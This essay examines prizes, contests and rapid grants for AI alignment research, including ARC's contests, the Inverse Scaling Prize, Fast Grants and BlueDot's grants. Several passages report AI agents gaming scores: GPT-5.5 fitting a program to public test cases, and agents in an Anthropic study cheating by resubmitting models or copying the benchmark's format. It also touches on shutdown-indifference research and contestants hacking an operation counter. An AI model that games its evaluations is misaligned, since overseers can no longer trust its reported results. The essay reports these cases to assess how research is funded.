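AI Alignment Awards used much of ARC's approach in two contests on older problems. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded them. One was on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on designing an AI that lets people switch it off. AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000 and said the contests were aimed mainly at people who had never done alignment research.

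It received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, so the largest prizes again went unclaimed. The judges' comments, which AI Alignment Awards published with the results in July 2023, show why entries won. Thane Ruthenis received $11,000 for an entry on how training produces goals that its designers didn't intend. The judge, John Wentworth, wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for an idea that was new to Wentworth but had little technical development.

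Elliott Thornley's entry, which won $16,000, was closer to a result. He proved that, under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try either to stop people pressing its off switch or to get them to press it. He then looked for the condition that designers could most safely give up, and proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier or later, so that they have no reason to spend effort on changing when it happens. Thornley later published the theorems in a philosophy journal. The judge, Nate Soares, called the entry a great start and wanted a shorter version that went deeper.

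Another prize went to a paper by Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers properly avoided a conflict of interest by dividing the $6,000 among the other three. The paper was a substantial experimental study by Anthropic researchers, who would almost certainly have written it without a prize.

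Machine learning researchers criticised the judging panel. One counted a single first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among the four named judges. He thought outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but couldn't find a senior researcher who took its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping to run a rival contest with partly measurable criteria, agreed that the large sums, subjective judging and insular panel would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. Another researcher in the field said two of the judges held what he called a minority view, that alignment needed a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat more modest proposals.

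The organisers answered that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that established researchers were not their main audience. That reply is fair if they wanted to find beginners, but weaker if they wanted the best available answers, because the people most likely to have them may stay away.

Open Philanthropy also ran a contest for essays that might change its views about AI, with first prizes of $50,000. In addition to the winners' prizes, it gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament about existential risk. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute, so the prize can't have had much effect beyond recognition.

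### Finding people and finding answers

Karnofsky wrote that the ELK contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for ARC to hire. ARC learned little about the problem from proposals that repeated ideas it already had, but they helped it identify people who had reached the same ideas in a few weeks as full-time researchers. ARC had planned for this, and said in the rules that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it.

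ARC also feared that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. A contest lets them find out privately and easily whether they are suited to the work, without a job interview. Karnofsky, who ran a grantmaking organisation and was not a machine learning researcher, would have won $15,000 in the first batch if his seat on the board had not made him ineligible.

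Two of the eight winners in that batch now hold senior posts in the field. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000, is ARC's president and executive director. He earned a doctorate in set theory and then worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Because he was already an experienced researcher, the contest may have helped introduce him to ARC but did not bring him into the field.

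Sam Marks, who won the largest prize in the batch, $20,000, was a doctoral student in pure mathematics at Harvard. According to his page, *Samuel Marks*, he finished in 2023 and took a research post studying the inner workings of language models. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty and on auditing models. His LessWrong page, *Sam Marks*, includes work from 2025 on detecting lies and on getting language models to reveal secret knowledge. This experimental work is related to the ELK problem, which the research group EleutherAI also took up in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

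Neither man's profile attributes his career to the prize. Someone willing to spend January on ARC's long, dense technical report was probably already on the way into alignment. These two are also the easiest winners to trace because they did well. Comparing the later careers of entrants just above and just below the cutoff would give a fairer estimate of the prize's effect, especially since ARC's standards wavered and luck must have decided some of those cases.

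The contest also influenced people who won nothing. Entrants in Berkeley held weekend retreats on the problem and discussed it over lunch and dinner. One asked a friend from Pennsylvania to come and work on it, and she stayed and later took a research residency at Anthropic. Another entrant said he had spent a lot of time on approaches that failed but had learned some basics of modern machine learning. The contest may also have had a drawback, since a group of newcomers spent their first months on one organisation's problem, framed in that organisation's terms.

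The $274,000 that ARC spent on the ELK prize was a reasonable price for meeting dozens of able people if ARC hired even one who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but it was an expensive way to get answers. The AI Alignment Prize, on a much smaller budget, got two important pieces of writing finished but mostly rewarded people the field already knew.

A contest also can't support the people it finds. After the AI Alignment Prize closed, one commenter concluded that beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes competition, and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others replied that money would not produce more mentors, because almost everyone able to mentor was already doing it. Marks got that help from the MATS training programme a few months after his prize, in the summer of 2022 according to MATS's *Sam Marks*.

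## Contests scored by computer: the Inverse Scaling Prize and ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's staff read 197 proposals for the ELK prize and apologised for how roughly they had judged them. If a computer can score the entries, a sponsor can accept far more of them, entrants learn their scores immediately, and nobody wins on reputation. But the sponsor has to find a numerical measure of what it wants, and entrants will look for the easiest way to improve their scores.

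### Prizes for finding failures

Language models usually improve as they get larger and train on more data. In 2022 a group of researchers, several of them at New York University and FAR.AI, launched the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger models do worse. Such tasks might expose flaws in how developers train models. Sam Bowman, one of the organisers, had criticised the subjective judging in AI Alignment Awards.

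Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize submitted at least 300 questions with answers, results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and an argument for why the models' failure mattered (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). One winning task asked models to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. Small models guessed, while many larger ones consistently chose 93786.33, which has two decimal places, instead of 94000. Another asked models to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake.

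An entrant to the Inverse Scaling Prize could have made any good model look bad by marking wrong answers as right. The organisers therefore paid contractors to answer a sample of each winning task's questions, and the contractors agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time. An entrant could also have picked questions that happened to confuse GPT-3, so the organisers repeated the tests on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind.

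The $250,000 pool consisted of a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. People who entered the first round could use the organisers' feedback to improve their task for the second. The organisers awarded only third prizes, eleven instead of the planned ten, for a total of $55,000. Many tasks did show larger models doing worse, but McKenzie and colleagues thought none showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world. Computer scoring could show that the effect existed, but people still had to judge its importance. This scoring also helped outsiders. One winner entered anonymously as "The Floating Droid", which would have been a disadvantage with a grantmaker who relies on applicants' track records.

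Many of the effects soon reversed in a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, which had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest one. Performance still fell steadily on four tasks and rose steadily on one. When the researchers put a single worked example before each question, performance on those four tasks also levelled off or began to rise.

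Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that medium-sized models learn to do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as counting decimal places, and that larger models learn to ignore it. They also warn that the tasks were not solved, since on several of the six the largest model still did no better than the smallest. The prize therefore produced a good set of tasks, but its results were a poor guide to how later models would fail. The tasks were cheap at $5,000 each, and Wei and colleagues could discover the reversal only because the organisers had published the data.

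The Center for AI Safety later ran SafeBench, a year-long competition for new benchmarks (standard sets of scored test tasks). Schmidt Sciences provided $250,000 for prizes. Three entries won $50,000 each and five others received awards. AgentDojo, one of the three first-prize winners, tests whether an AI agent can resist attacks and still do its job. In *AgentDojo wins the Center for AI Safety SafeBench competition*, the developer pratikdhanave (2025) wrote that AgentDojo had shaped the tests for a product called Genie, which check in the same run that the software blocks attacks and lets legitimate requests through. Use by other people is better evidence of a benchmark's value than the prize, though this is only one user.

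### Predicting a network without running it

In May 2026 ARC tried computer scoring on its own research problem, with the contest platform AIcrowd. Entrants to the White-Box Estimation Challenge write a program that takes a neural network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) and predicts the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. The weights are also random, so the network has learned nothing.

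Sometimes a neuron's average output can be calculated from the weights, without running the network. Suppose a neuron in the first layer receives two inputs through weights of 3 and 4. The inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so their weighted sum also follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so its average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

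In later layers the inputs no longer follow a bell curve and they depend on one another, so there is no exact formula. Entrants can use approximate formulas, whose errors build up from layer to layer, or they can sample, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling can be made as accurate as needed with enough runs, but halving the typical error takes four times as many. In the first prize round, the computing limit allowed roughly 65,000 runs per network.

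A program's score is its average squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, and the lowest score wins. Using less than a minimum share of the budget doesn't lower the score further. Entrants can use any method, including sampling.

The challenge's link to alignment is indirect. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC eventually wants to know whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing the system on many inputs may not reveal this, because a highly intelligent system may not fall for a trap, so ARC hopes to get the answer from the system's weights instead. It plans to start with random networks and then adapt its methods to each step of training. ARC's existing formulas beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

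ARC calls this plan a bet, and it is unlikely to succeed. A random network has no hidden aims to detect, and methods that work on it may fail once training has given the weights some structure. But solutions to this problem can be scored clearly, and ARC had found few parts of its agenda where that was possible.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | from 28 May | 18 June to 31 July | until 17 October |
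| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes for the best scores | none | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize at ARC's discretion | none | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The prize pool started at $100,000 and grew to $150,000 when AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced more money for the earlier phase. Contestants who help others or report faults can also win awards, typically $500 to $5,000.

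### How far the entries beat sampling

The prizes depend on re-running each team's chosen programs on new networks, and the Phase 2 winners were due on 15 November. The scores below come from Phase 1's public leaderboard, which used 50 networks that entrants could study, so the re-run may change the order. jamesrahenry collected them for *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), with help from a language model. For comparison, the grader ran its own plain sampler on the same networks.

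| Entry | Method | Score (billionths) | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob | unpublished | 18 | 35 times better |
| Team Puffi, entry for the score | evenly spread sampling plus a correction | 91 | 7 times better |
| Grader's reference | plain sampling | 647 | |
| Team Puffi, entry for ARC's own prize | formulas | 1,653 | 2.6 times worse |
| keenanpepper | formulas learned from about 500,000 networks | 1,950 | 3 times worse |

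Ednacob's squared error was about one-eighteenth of the reference sampler's. The program also used only half the budget, which accounts for the rest of the 35-fold lead.

Several of the best published entries chose their inputs in the same way. Doubling every input to these networks doubles every output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. Random directions leave gaps and clusters, so four teams used a known mathematical construction that spreads 66,048 directions very evenly. One contestant, kaileh57, then proved that in an idealised version of the network, no fixed set of that many directions could do noticeably better, as long as none has a negative weight. Ednacob's result is about five times more accurate than these methods, so it probably uses a different idea.

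Formulas, which ARC wanted to improve, did badly. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one contestant began with formulas and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better. Another contestant, trim_qewas, replaced the approximations in a standard formula method with the true values, which is possible on a practice network with enough computing power. Even with them, the method would have come only about fifth on the leaderboard at the time.

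This is an example of Goodhart's law, although most of these entrants did nothing wrong. ARC wants to avoid sampling because it can miss rare, deliberately hidden behaviour, but the contest asked for averages over random inputs, which sampling estimates well. The score therefore rewarded the approach that ARC expects to fail on the systems it cares about, and a careful entrant who wanted the $25,000 first prize had little reason to work on anything else.

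ARC responded by making the network wider and shallower so that formula-based methods would be more competitive, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains. Jamesrahenry's measurements suggest that this should help. At Phase 1's dimensions, basic formulas and plain sampling were almost exactly level. At a width of 1,024 neurons, formulas stayed ahead until the network was at least 48 layers deep, and the Phase 2 network has only 16 layers. But the comparison was with plain sampling, and evenly spread sampling is several times better.

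### The prize that ARC judges itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reserved part of the prize money for entries that a score might undervalue. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) award this prize to the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in entries that depend heavily on sampling, constants tuned to improve the score, careful speed optimisation, or code that a language model has optimised until nobody can follow it. It makes an exception for clever sampling that exploits an interesting fact about the network's structure.

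ARC encourages entrants to use language models, and says it wants to find out how much they can do on a problem with a clear score. It accepts code written by a model as long as people can work out what it does. Entrants have to say how much a model wrote, and if they aren't sure why their code works, they have to label the explanation as a guess. ARC may skip a submission if it notices dubious claims stated with confidence. ARC is more lenient toward AI-written work than Max Harms was toward AI-written grant applications. It can be, because the program has already passed a test that doesn't depend on how well the entrant writes.

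The judges will probably begin with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, roughly ten and possibly more according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). This saves time but brings back the problem the prize should solve, because ARC may never read the best work on formulas if samplers fill the top ten. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* explains that the team entered a formula method because they wanted to try something more mechanistic, meaning something that works out the answer from the weights. They knew its score was poor, and they filed a separate entry in case they finished near the top.

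The discretionary prize has at least got some contestants to publish their work. As jamesrahenry points out, a contestant competing on score does best to keep a good method secret, while one competing on explanation has to reveal it. One participant looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that had beaten their own, almost all without a write-up. About twenty others did publish, which helped their rivals. Keenanpepper released data on 500,000 networks that at least two other entrants used, and pranay212 combined two teams' published methods into a more accurate one. Winners of score prizes have to release their code under an open licence or give up the money, so their methods should become public after the contest.

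### Gaming the score

ARC warned at the start that its tool for counting operations was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory. For most of Phase 1, two entries led the public leaderboard with scores about 6,800 and 430 times better than plain sampling, far beyond what any published method could explain. AIcrowd removed both in August, and one of the entrants reappeared in the middle of the leaderboard. As of 18 August, nobody had publicly explained how the two programs worked, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they exploited the counter, the test networks or something else.

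The contestant mliston found a fault in the counter. For one operation, it counted the multiplications but not the additions, which roughly doubled the budget for anyone who used that operation. Mliston had used it to reach eleventh place, then reported the fault to the organisers and declared the score invalid.

Jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311 entrants, also describes people using hundreds of submissions to fit their programs to the 50 public networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which is very unlikely by chance. AIcrowd replied that it also tests every entry on 50 private networks to detect this kind of overfitting, and that only the re-run on new networks would decide the prizes. A participant had also calculated that the public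 networks were unusually easy, which would happen by chance about one time in 500, so even an honest entrant who tuned a program on them may do worse in the re-run.

Language models can overfit without being told to. The contestant violeta used GPT-5.5 to improve a program, then had another model check the work and found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test cases. Violeta then stopped the models from evaluating their programs on test networks that the models had generated.

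Testing on new networks takes care of overfitting but would not catch a program that cheats the counter. Computer scoring saves the sponsor the work of reading entries, but checking for cheating takes up much of the time saved. AIcrowd tightened the rules in Phase 2. Programs now have to do all their arithmetic through the counting tool, with no compiled code or parallel processes, and each team can submit 10 programs a day instead of 50. Automated checks examine every submission, AI agents may look into anything suspicious, and a person reviews what they can't settle. AIcrowd also planned to correct faults in the counter and re-score the affected entries before the final selection.

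The organisers probably could not have avoided this, because any limit on computing has to be measured and people will study how it is measured. Still, some of the effort was wasted. In andrei_bulzan's entry, work outside the counting tool took 0.4% of the running time but made up 12% of the computing counted against the limit, because AIcrowd counted such work at a high rate to discourage it. Reducing that 12% improves the entry's score, but ARC learns nothing about neural networks from it.

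### When the entrants are automated

According to nearly every write-up from the last week of Phase 1, AI agents ran most of the experiments under a person's direction. Bulzan used billions of tokens and never opened a code editor. He suggested that so many teams may have arrived at similar methods because they used the same models. If so, four teams building the same set of directions is weaker evidence that it was the natural solution, and a large field of entrants explores fewer ideas than its size suggests.

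In 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested what AI agents could do with almost no direction. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

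The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If a model gave acceptable answers 60% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed a quarter of the gap. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate benchmark that they didn't know about measured whether the improvement carried over. On that benchmark, the leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures.

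Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures, to propose methods within eight hours. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

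The setup gave the agents an advantage. The researchers could not test an idea, see the result and improve it. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best would inflate its score even if all the methods were equally good. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Researchers at the leading labs might also have done better with more time and a stronger incentive.

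Agents also tried to raise their scores by cheating, as contest entrants sometimes do. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier result, and in others it made training data that copied the benchmark's format. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The score also left out some of the harm done by legitimate methods. A separate check rejected any method that badly damaged the model's general abilities, but it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

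Agents still cost far less than researchers. Chen and colleagues put an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing for training. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so the same money would pay one of them for about six hours. A sponsor who has a trustworthy score for an alignment problem may do better to run agents on it than to announce a prize and wait months for entries.

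A prize can still bring in money and ingenuity that the sponsor doesn't have. Phase 1 of ARC's challenge offered $50,000 in main prizes, or about $160 per entrant, and the entrants paid for their own AI models and computing. They also found faults in the scoring that the organisers had missed, proved theorems about the methods, and disagreed in public about why the methods worked. Ednacob's result was far better than those of the published methods that other people had built with help from the same AI models. ARC would learn most from seeing how ednacob did it, which is a reason to pay for the explanation as well as the score.

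Automated researchers need a benchmark to work towards, but Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have none, because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Sponsors could offer prizes for noticing such failures and finding ways to measure them, as the Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench did. People would have to judge the entries, since no program can yet score how much a new failure matters. Sponsors would also have to keep paying for new tests, because tests become easier as models improve. On six of the eleven Inverse Scaling tasks, the downward trend had begun to reverse before the organisers published their paper.

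## Fast Grants and rapid grants for AI safety

The funder of a fast grant decides within days, based on a form that takes less than an hour to fill in, and pays in advance. Contest entrants, by contrast, pay for their own computing and may wait months to learn whether they have won. The fast-grant approach comes from a Covid-19 research scheme called Fast Grants, and funders of AI safety research have since tried versions of it.

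### Covid money in 48 hours

In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, found that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on Covid-19. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. The three launched Fast Grants in April, about ten days after they had the idea. They wanted an application form that took under 30 minutes to fill in and a decision within 48 hours. They described how it went in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), an article for the venture capital firm a16z.

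Only scientists who ran their own labs or research programmes and were already working on Covid-19 could apply to Fast Grants. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in the first week, with almost no spam. Over 2020 they raised more than $50 million, much of it from individuals, some of whom gave over a million dollars without speaking to the founders. They made more than 260 grants from more than 6,000 applications, so about one in 23 succeeded. The grants averaged roughly $190,000 if the founders paid out nearly all the money.

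Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers and from leading universities and labs, read the Fast Grants applications. At least three reviewed each funded proposal, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted to fund projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process similarly gives weight to enthusiasm. The first decisions came within 48 hours, but later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers were checking earlier results. Grantees had to publish free preprints and send a one-paragraph update each month, and they could move the money to any other Covid-19 research.

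The grants paid for a team at Yale to show that saliva tests worked as well as nasal swabs, which were scarce. They also allowed Addgene, a nonprofit that supplies biological materials to other labs, to stay open, and helped American labs sequence about six times as many virus samples around the start of 2021. By mid-2021 about 356 papers credited Fast Grants. The founders said that many of their grants had led to nothing useful, as they had expected, and that the scheme had no effect on when vaccines arrived.

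A list of successes drawn up a year after grants are made can look quite different later. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (2021) counted the TOGETHER trial, which tested the antidepressant fluvoxamine, among the successes. The trial's interim results suggested that the drug, a common generic, cut hospital admissions by about 40%. The published figure was lower, at about a third, and in 2022 the American drug regulator refused to authorise fluvoxamine for emergency use against Covid-19 because it found the evidence insufficient.

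The founders of Fast Grants were disappointed that very few of the American drug trials they funded took place. University ethics boards and administrators were slow to approve the trials, so researchers who received money in two days then had to wait for permission to start. Alignment researchers seldom need an ethics board's approval, but they may have to wait for a collaborator, computing or access to a company's model. A quick grant helps them only if they are short of money.

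### What the grantees said

The founders surveyed their grantees in 2021. Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months.

These answers probably overstate the effect. Scientists who have received money on easy terms, and may want more, have a reason to be generous to the funder. Even an honest grantee can only guess what would have happened without the grant. The founders were more cautious, and thought most grantees might have raised the money eventually. They estimated that Fast Grants had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. That could have saved many lives in a pandemic, but it is a much smaller claim than that the work would never have been done.

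The founders turned down more than 5,700 applications and could have asked the applicants who narrowly missed out what became of their projects. They reported no such comparison with funded projects, and no outsider seems to have made one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* credits Fast Grants with breakthroughs, but it is a proposal for changing the NIH, not an evaluation of the program.

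### How a funder buys speed

Each of the twenty reviewers worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That is 400 to 800 hours in total, or four to eight minutes for each of the 6,000 applications. Four part-time staff did the rest of the work, and the university centre that hosted the scheme took less than 3% of the money.

Fast Grants could work with so little review because it only accepted applications from heads of labs, whom universities and earlier funders had already vetted. This rule also explains the lack of spam. A fund for newcomers to alignment has no such filter, and it now has to deal with AI-written applications like those Max Harms received.

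A funder can also decide faster if each mistake loses little money. The US National Science Foundation has one programme for urgent research and another for exploratory research, and both skip outside peer review and cap their grants at a few hundred thousand dollars. According to the Institute for Progress, they usually pay in under a month, while ordinary federal science grants take nine to twelve months to review.

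A made-up example shows why the size of the grant matters. Suppose a fund has 100 applications and pays its reviewers $60 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each application costs $1,000 in total, while spending ten hours on each costs $60,000. Suppose also that half the projects it funds succeed when it chooses quickly, and 70% when it chooses carefully.

| Budget and grant size | Ten-minute review | Ten-hour review |
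|---|---|---|
| $120,000, in grants of $3,000 | 39 grants, about 20 successes | 20 grants, 14 successes |
| $1.26 million, in grants of $60,000 | 20 grants, 10 successes | 20 grants, 14 successes |

When grants are small, careful review uses up half the budget, and the fund does better by accepting more failures. When grants are large, review costs less than 5% of the budget and is worth the money. The example leaves out the harm from delay, which favors quick decisions, and any harm from bad projects, which favors careful review.

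Quick funding decisions tend to favour applicants who already look likely to succeed. The founders of Fast Grants had expected scientists at top universities to find plenty of money elsewhere, and thought the grants would be most useful to people at other institutions. Unlike the NIH, they gave no formal credit for an applicant's institution, but a large share of the grants still went to the top twenty institutions, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Many of those grantees had little or no other funding at the time.

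Those scientists may have sent in the best proposals. But the reviewers came from similar places and may have favored them, since a reviewer with five minutes and a short form has little to judge by except a name and a publication record. The founders did not report the top twenty's share of applications, and without it nobody can separate the two explanations. They doubted that more time for review would have changed many decisions, but they could have tested this by having a second panel spend an hour on each of 100 applications and counting how often it disagreed with the first.

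### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI brought the Fast Grants name into alignment research in December 2023, when its Superalignment team offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The company had set up the team that July to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

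OpenAI's application was short, but the process was fast only compared with government funders. Applications closed on 18 February 2024 and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, so someone who applied on the first day could wait three months. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days, according to its 2022 and 2023 figures.

Other funders welcomed the new money. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) that he had to pass on several alignment proposals because he couldn't fully evaluate them, and he suggested that the applicants try OpenAI. A generalist who makes small grants quickly may have money for alignment research but not know anyone who can judge the proposals.

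Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, reported that it funded 50 of about 2,700 applications for just under $10 million. Half the grants went to graduate students. About half the money went to work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the question of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model to use its full abilities as intended. The team had published its first paper on that question when it announced the grants. The awards brought more researchers to a problem that hardly anyone outside OpenAI had studied, but they also suggest that applicants benefited from following the funder's interests, as several of Harms's applicants did.

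OpenAI asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. It doesn't seem to have published a list of the projects or their results, so outsiders would have to search the acknowledgements of individual papers.

In May 2024, about three months after applications closed, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The students' one-year fellowships had most of their time left, but the people who had chosen their projects and had the most reason to read the updates were gone. OpenAI did not run a second round.

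When a company funds research through one of its own teams, grantees depend on that team's standing within the company, which they cannot see or influence. OpenAI's later gift to the British government's Alignment Project avoids some of this risk because people outside the company select the projects and check the work.

### BlueDot's rapid grants

BlueDot Impact has come much closer to the original model. It began by funding people on its own courses who could not afford the computing for their projects. The first version of these grants, described in *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, had a 15-minute form and a target of replying within two working days. By spring 2026 BlueDot had made 77 grants worth just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing or access to commercial models, so that people could test models, train small ones or repeat published studies.

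BlueDot then raised the maximum to $10,000 and later $20,000, and opened the scheme to events and travel. By late 2026 it had made 1,362 rapid grants worth $4.3 million, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*. It made almost 1,300 of them in about seven months, which is eight or nine every working day, and also handled the applications it rejected. BlueDot had about 20 staff, and Manifund found none with a job title related to grants.

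How quickly BlueDot decides depends on the size of the grant, as the example above suggests it should. The totals and averages below come from BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, and the times come from *Grants* and Manifund.

| Programme | Largest grant | Average decision time | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | $20,000 | 5 days | 1,359 | $4.3M | $3,200 |
| Career transition | $200,000 | 12 days | 84 | $5.3M | $63,000 |
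| Media | $200,000 | about 4 weeks | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed, for new projects and groups | $200,000 | about 4 weeks | 19 | $1.5M | $79,000 |

The 84 people changing career received more money in total than all the rapid grantees together. Applying took them about 45 minutes and they waited less than two weeks for a decision, which is quick for a grant that can cover someone's living costs for a year. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its own programme for career changers to BlueDot, which makes BlueDot's choice of grantees far more important.

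BlueDot says its course participants, former participants and facilitators are more likely to get a grant, as are active members of the AI safety and biosecurity communities. It uses course records to screen applicants, much as Fast Grants used professors' posts. Course records are a fairer filter, since far more people can take a course than can run a laboratory. But BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, so the scheme still excludes many capable people, even those who have finished its courses.

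BlueDot Impact has published very little about the results. Its post *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* says that the programme "worked" and that some of its less conventional grants were among its highest-impact bets, but it gives no measurements. The post also says that BlueDot sometimes approached people and encouraged them to apply for funding for work they were already doing. A grant can speed up or expand such work, but it is less likely to have caused it.

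BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) gives some idea of what small grants can pay for. It lists several write-ups of technical projects, though not which of them had grants. One project repeated a FAR.AI study of whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. Another used a published test for moral sycophancy, in which a model tells users that they are in the right, and found this behavior harder to measure than it seemed. Larger funders have little reason to handle a $500 proposal to repeat someone else's experiment. A few such checks would be worth having even if most of the projects taught only the people who did them.

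BlueDot could learn more about its grants at little expense. Every grantee has to send a short report within 60 days of finishing, so BlueDot should have hundreds of reports by now. It could publish the share of grants that led to a public result, and ask rejected applicants whether they did their projects anyway. This information matters more for BlueDot than for most funders, because it also trains many of the people it funds. If former students go on to work in AI safety, BlueDot can credit both its courses and its grants, even though some of those students would have done so without either.

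Scott Alexander published such a follow-up for his own small grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. Many grantees had not replied, and some of the results he did hear about were hard to classify, as many will be in any honest record of small grants. For example, one grant backed a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The proposal lost, but a rival reform that its opponents had put up to draw votes away from it unexpectedly passed.

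### Long grants that tolerate failure

The founders of Fast Grants also asked their grantees what they would do if they could spend their existing funding as they liked. Of those who answered, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue more ideas that other scientists think unlikely. This is a complaint about lack of control over research rather than delay. A funder that is slow to choose grantees can still let them decide what to work on.

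The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds biomedical scientists by appointing people instead of approving projects. Appointments now last seven years, but in the 1990s they lasted five. The first review was fairly lenient, and scientists whose appointments it didn't renew got money to wind down their work. By contrast, a typical National Institutes of Health grant lasts three to five years, pays for aims that the scientist set out in the proposal, and is hard to renew without results.

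Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied whether these terms change what scientists produce. They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on the NIH. HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed. If the HHMI scientists had gone from four papers a year to seven while the others went from four to five, the estimated effect of HHMI funding would be two papers a year.

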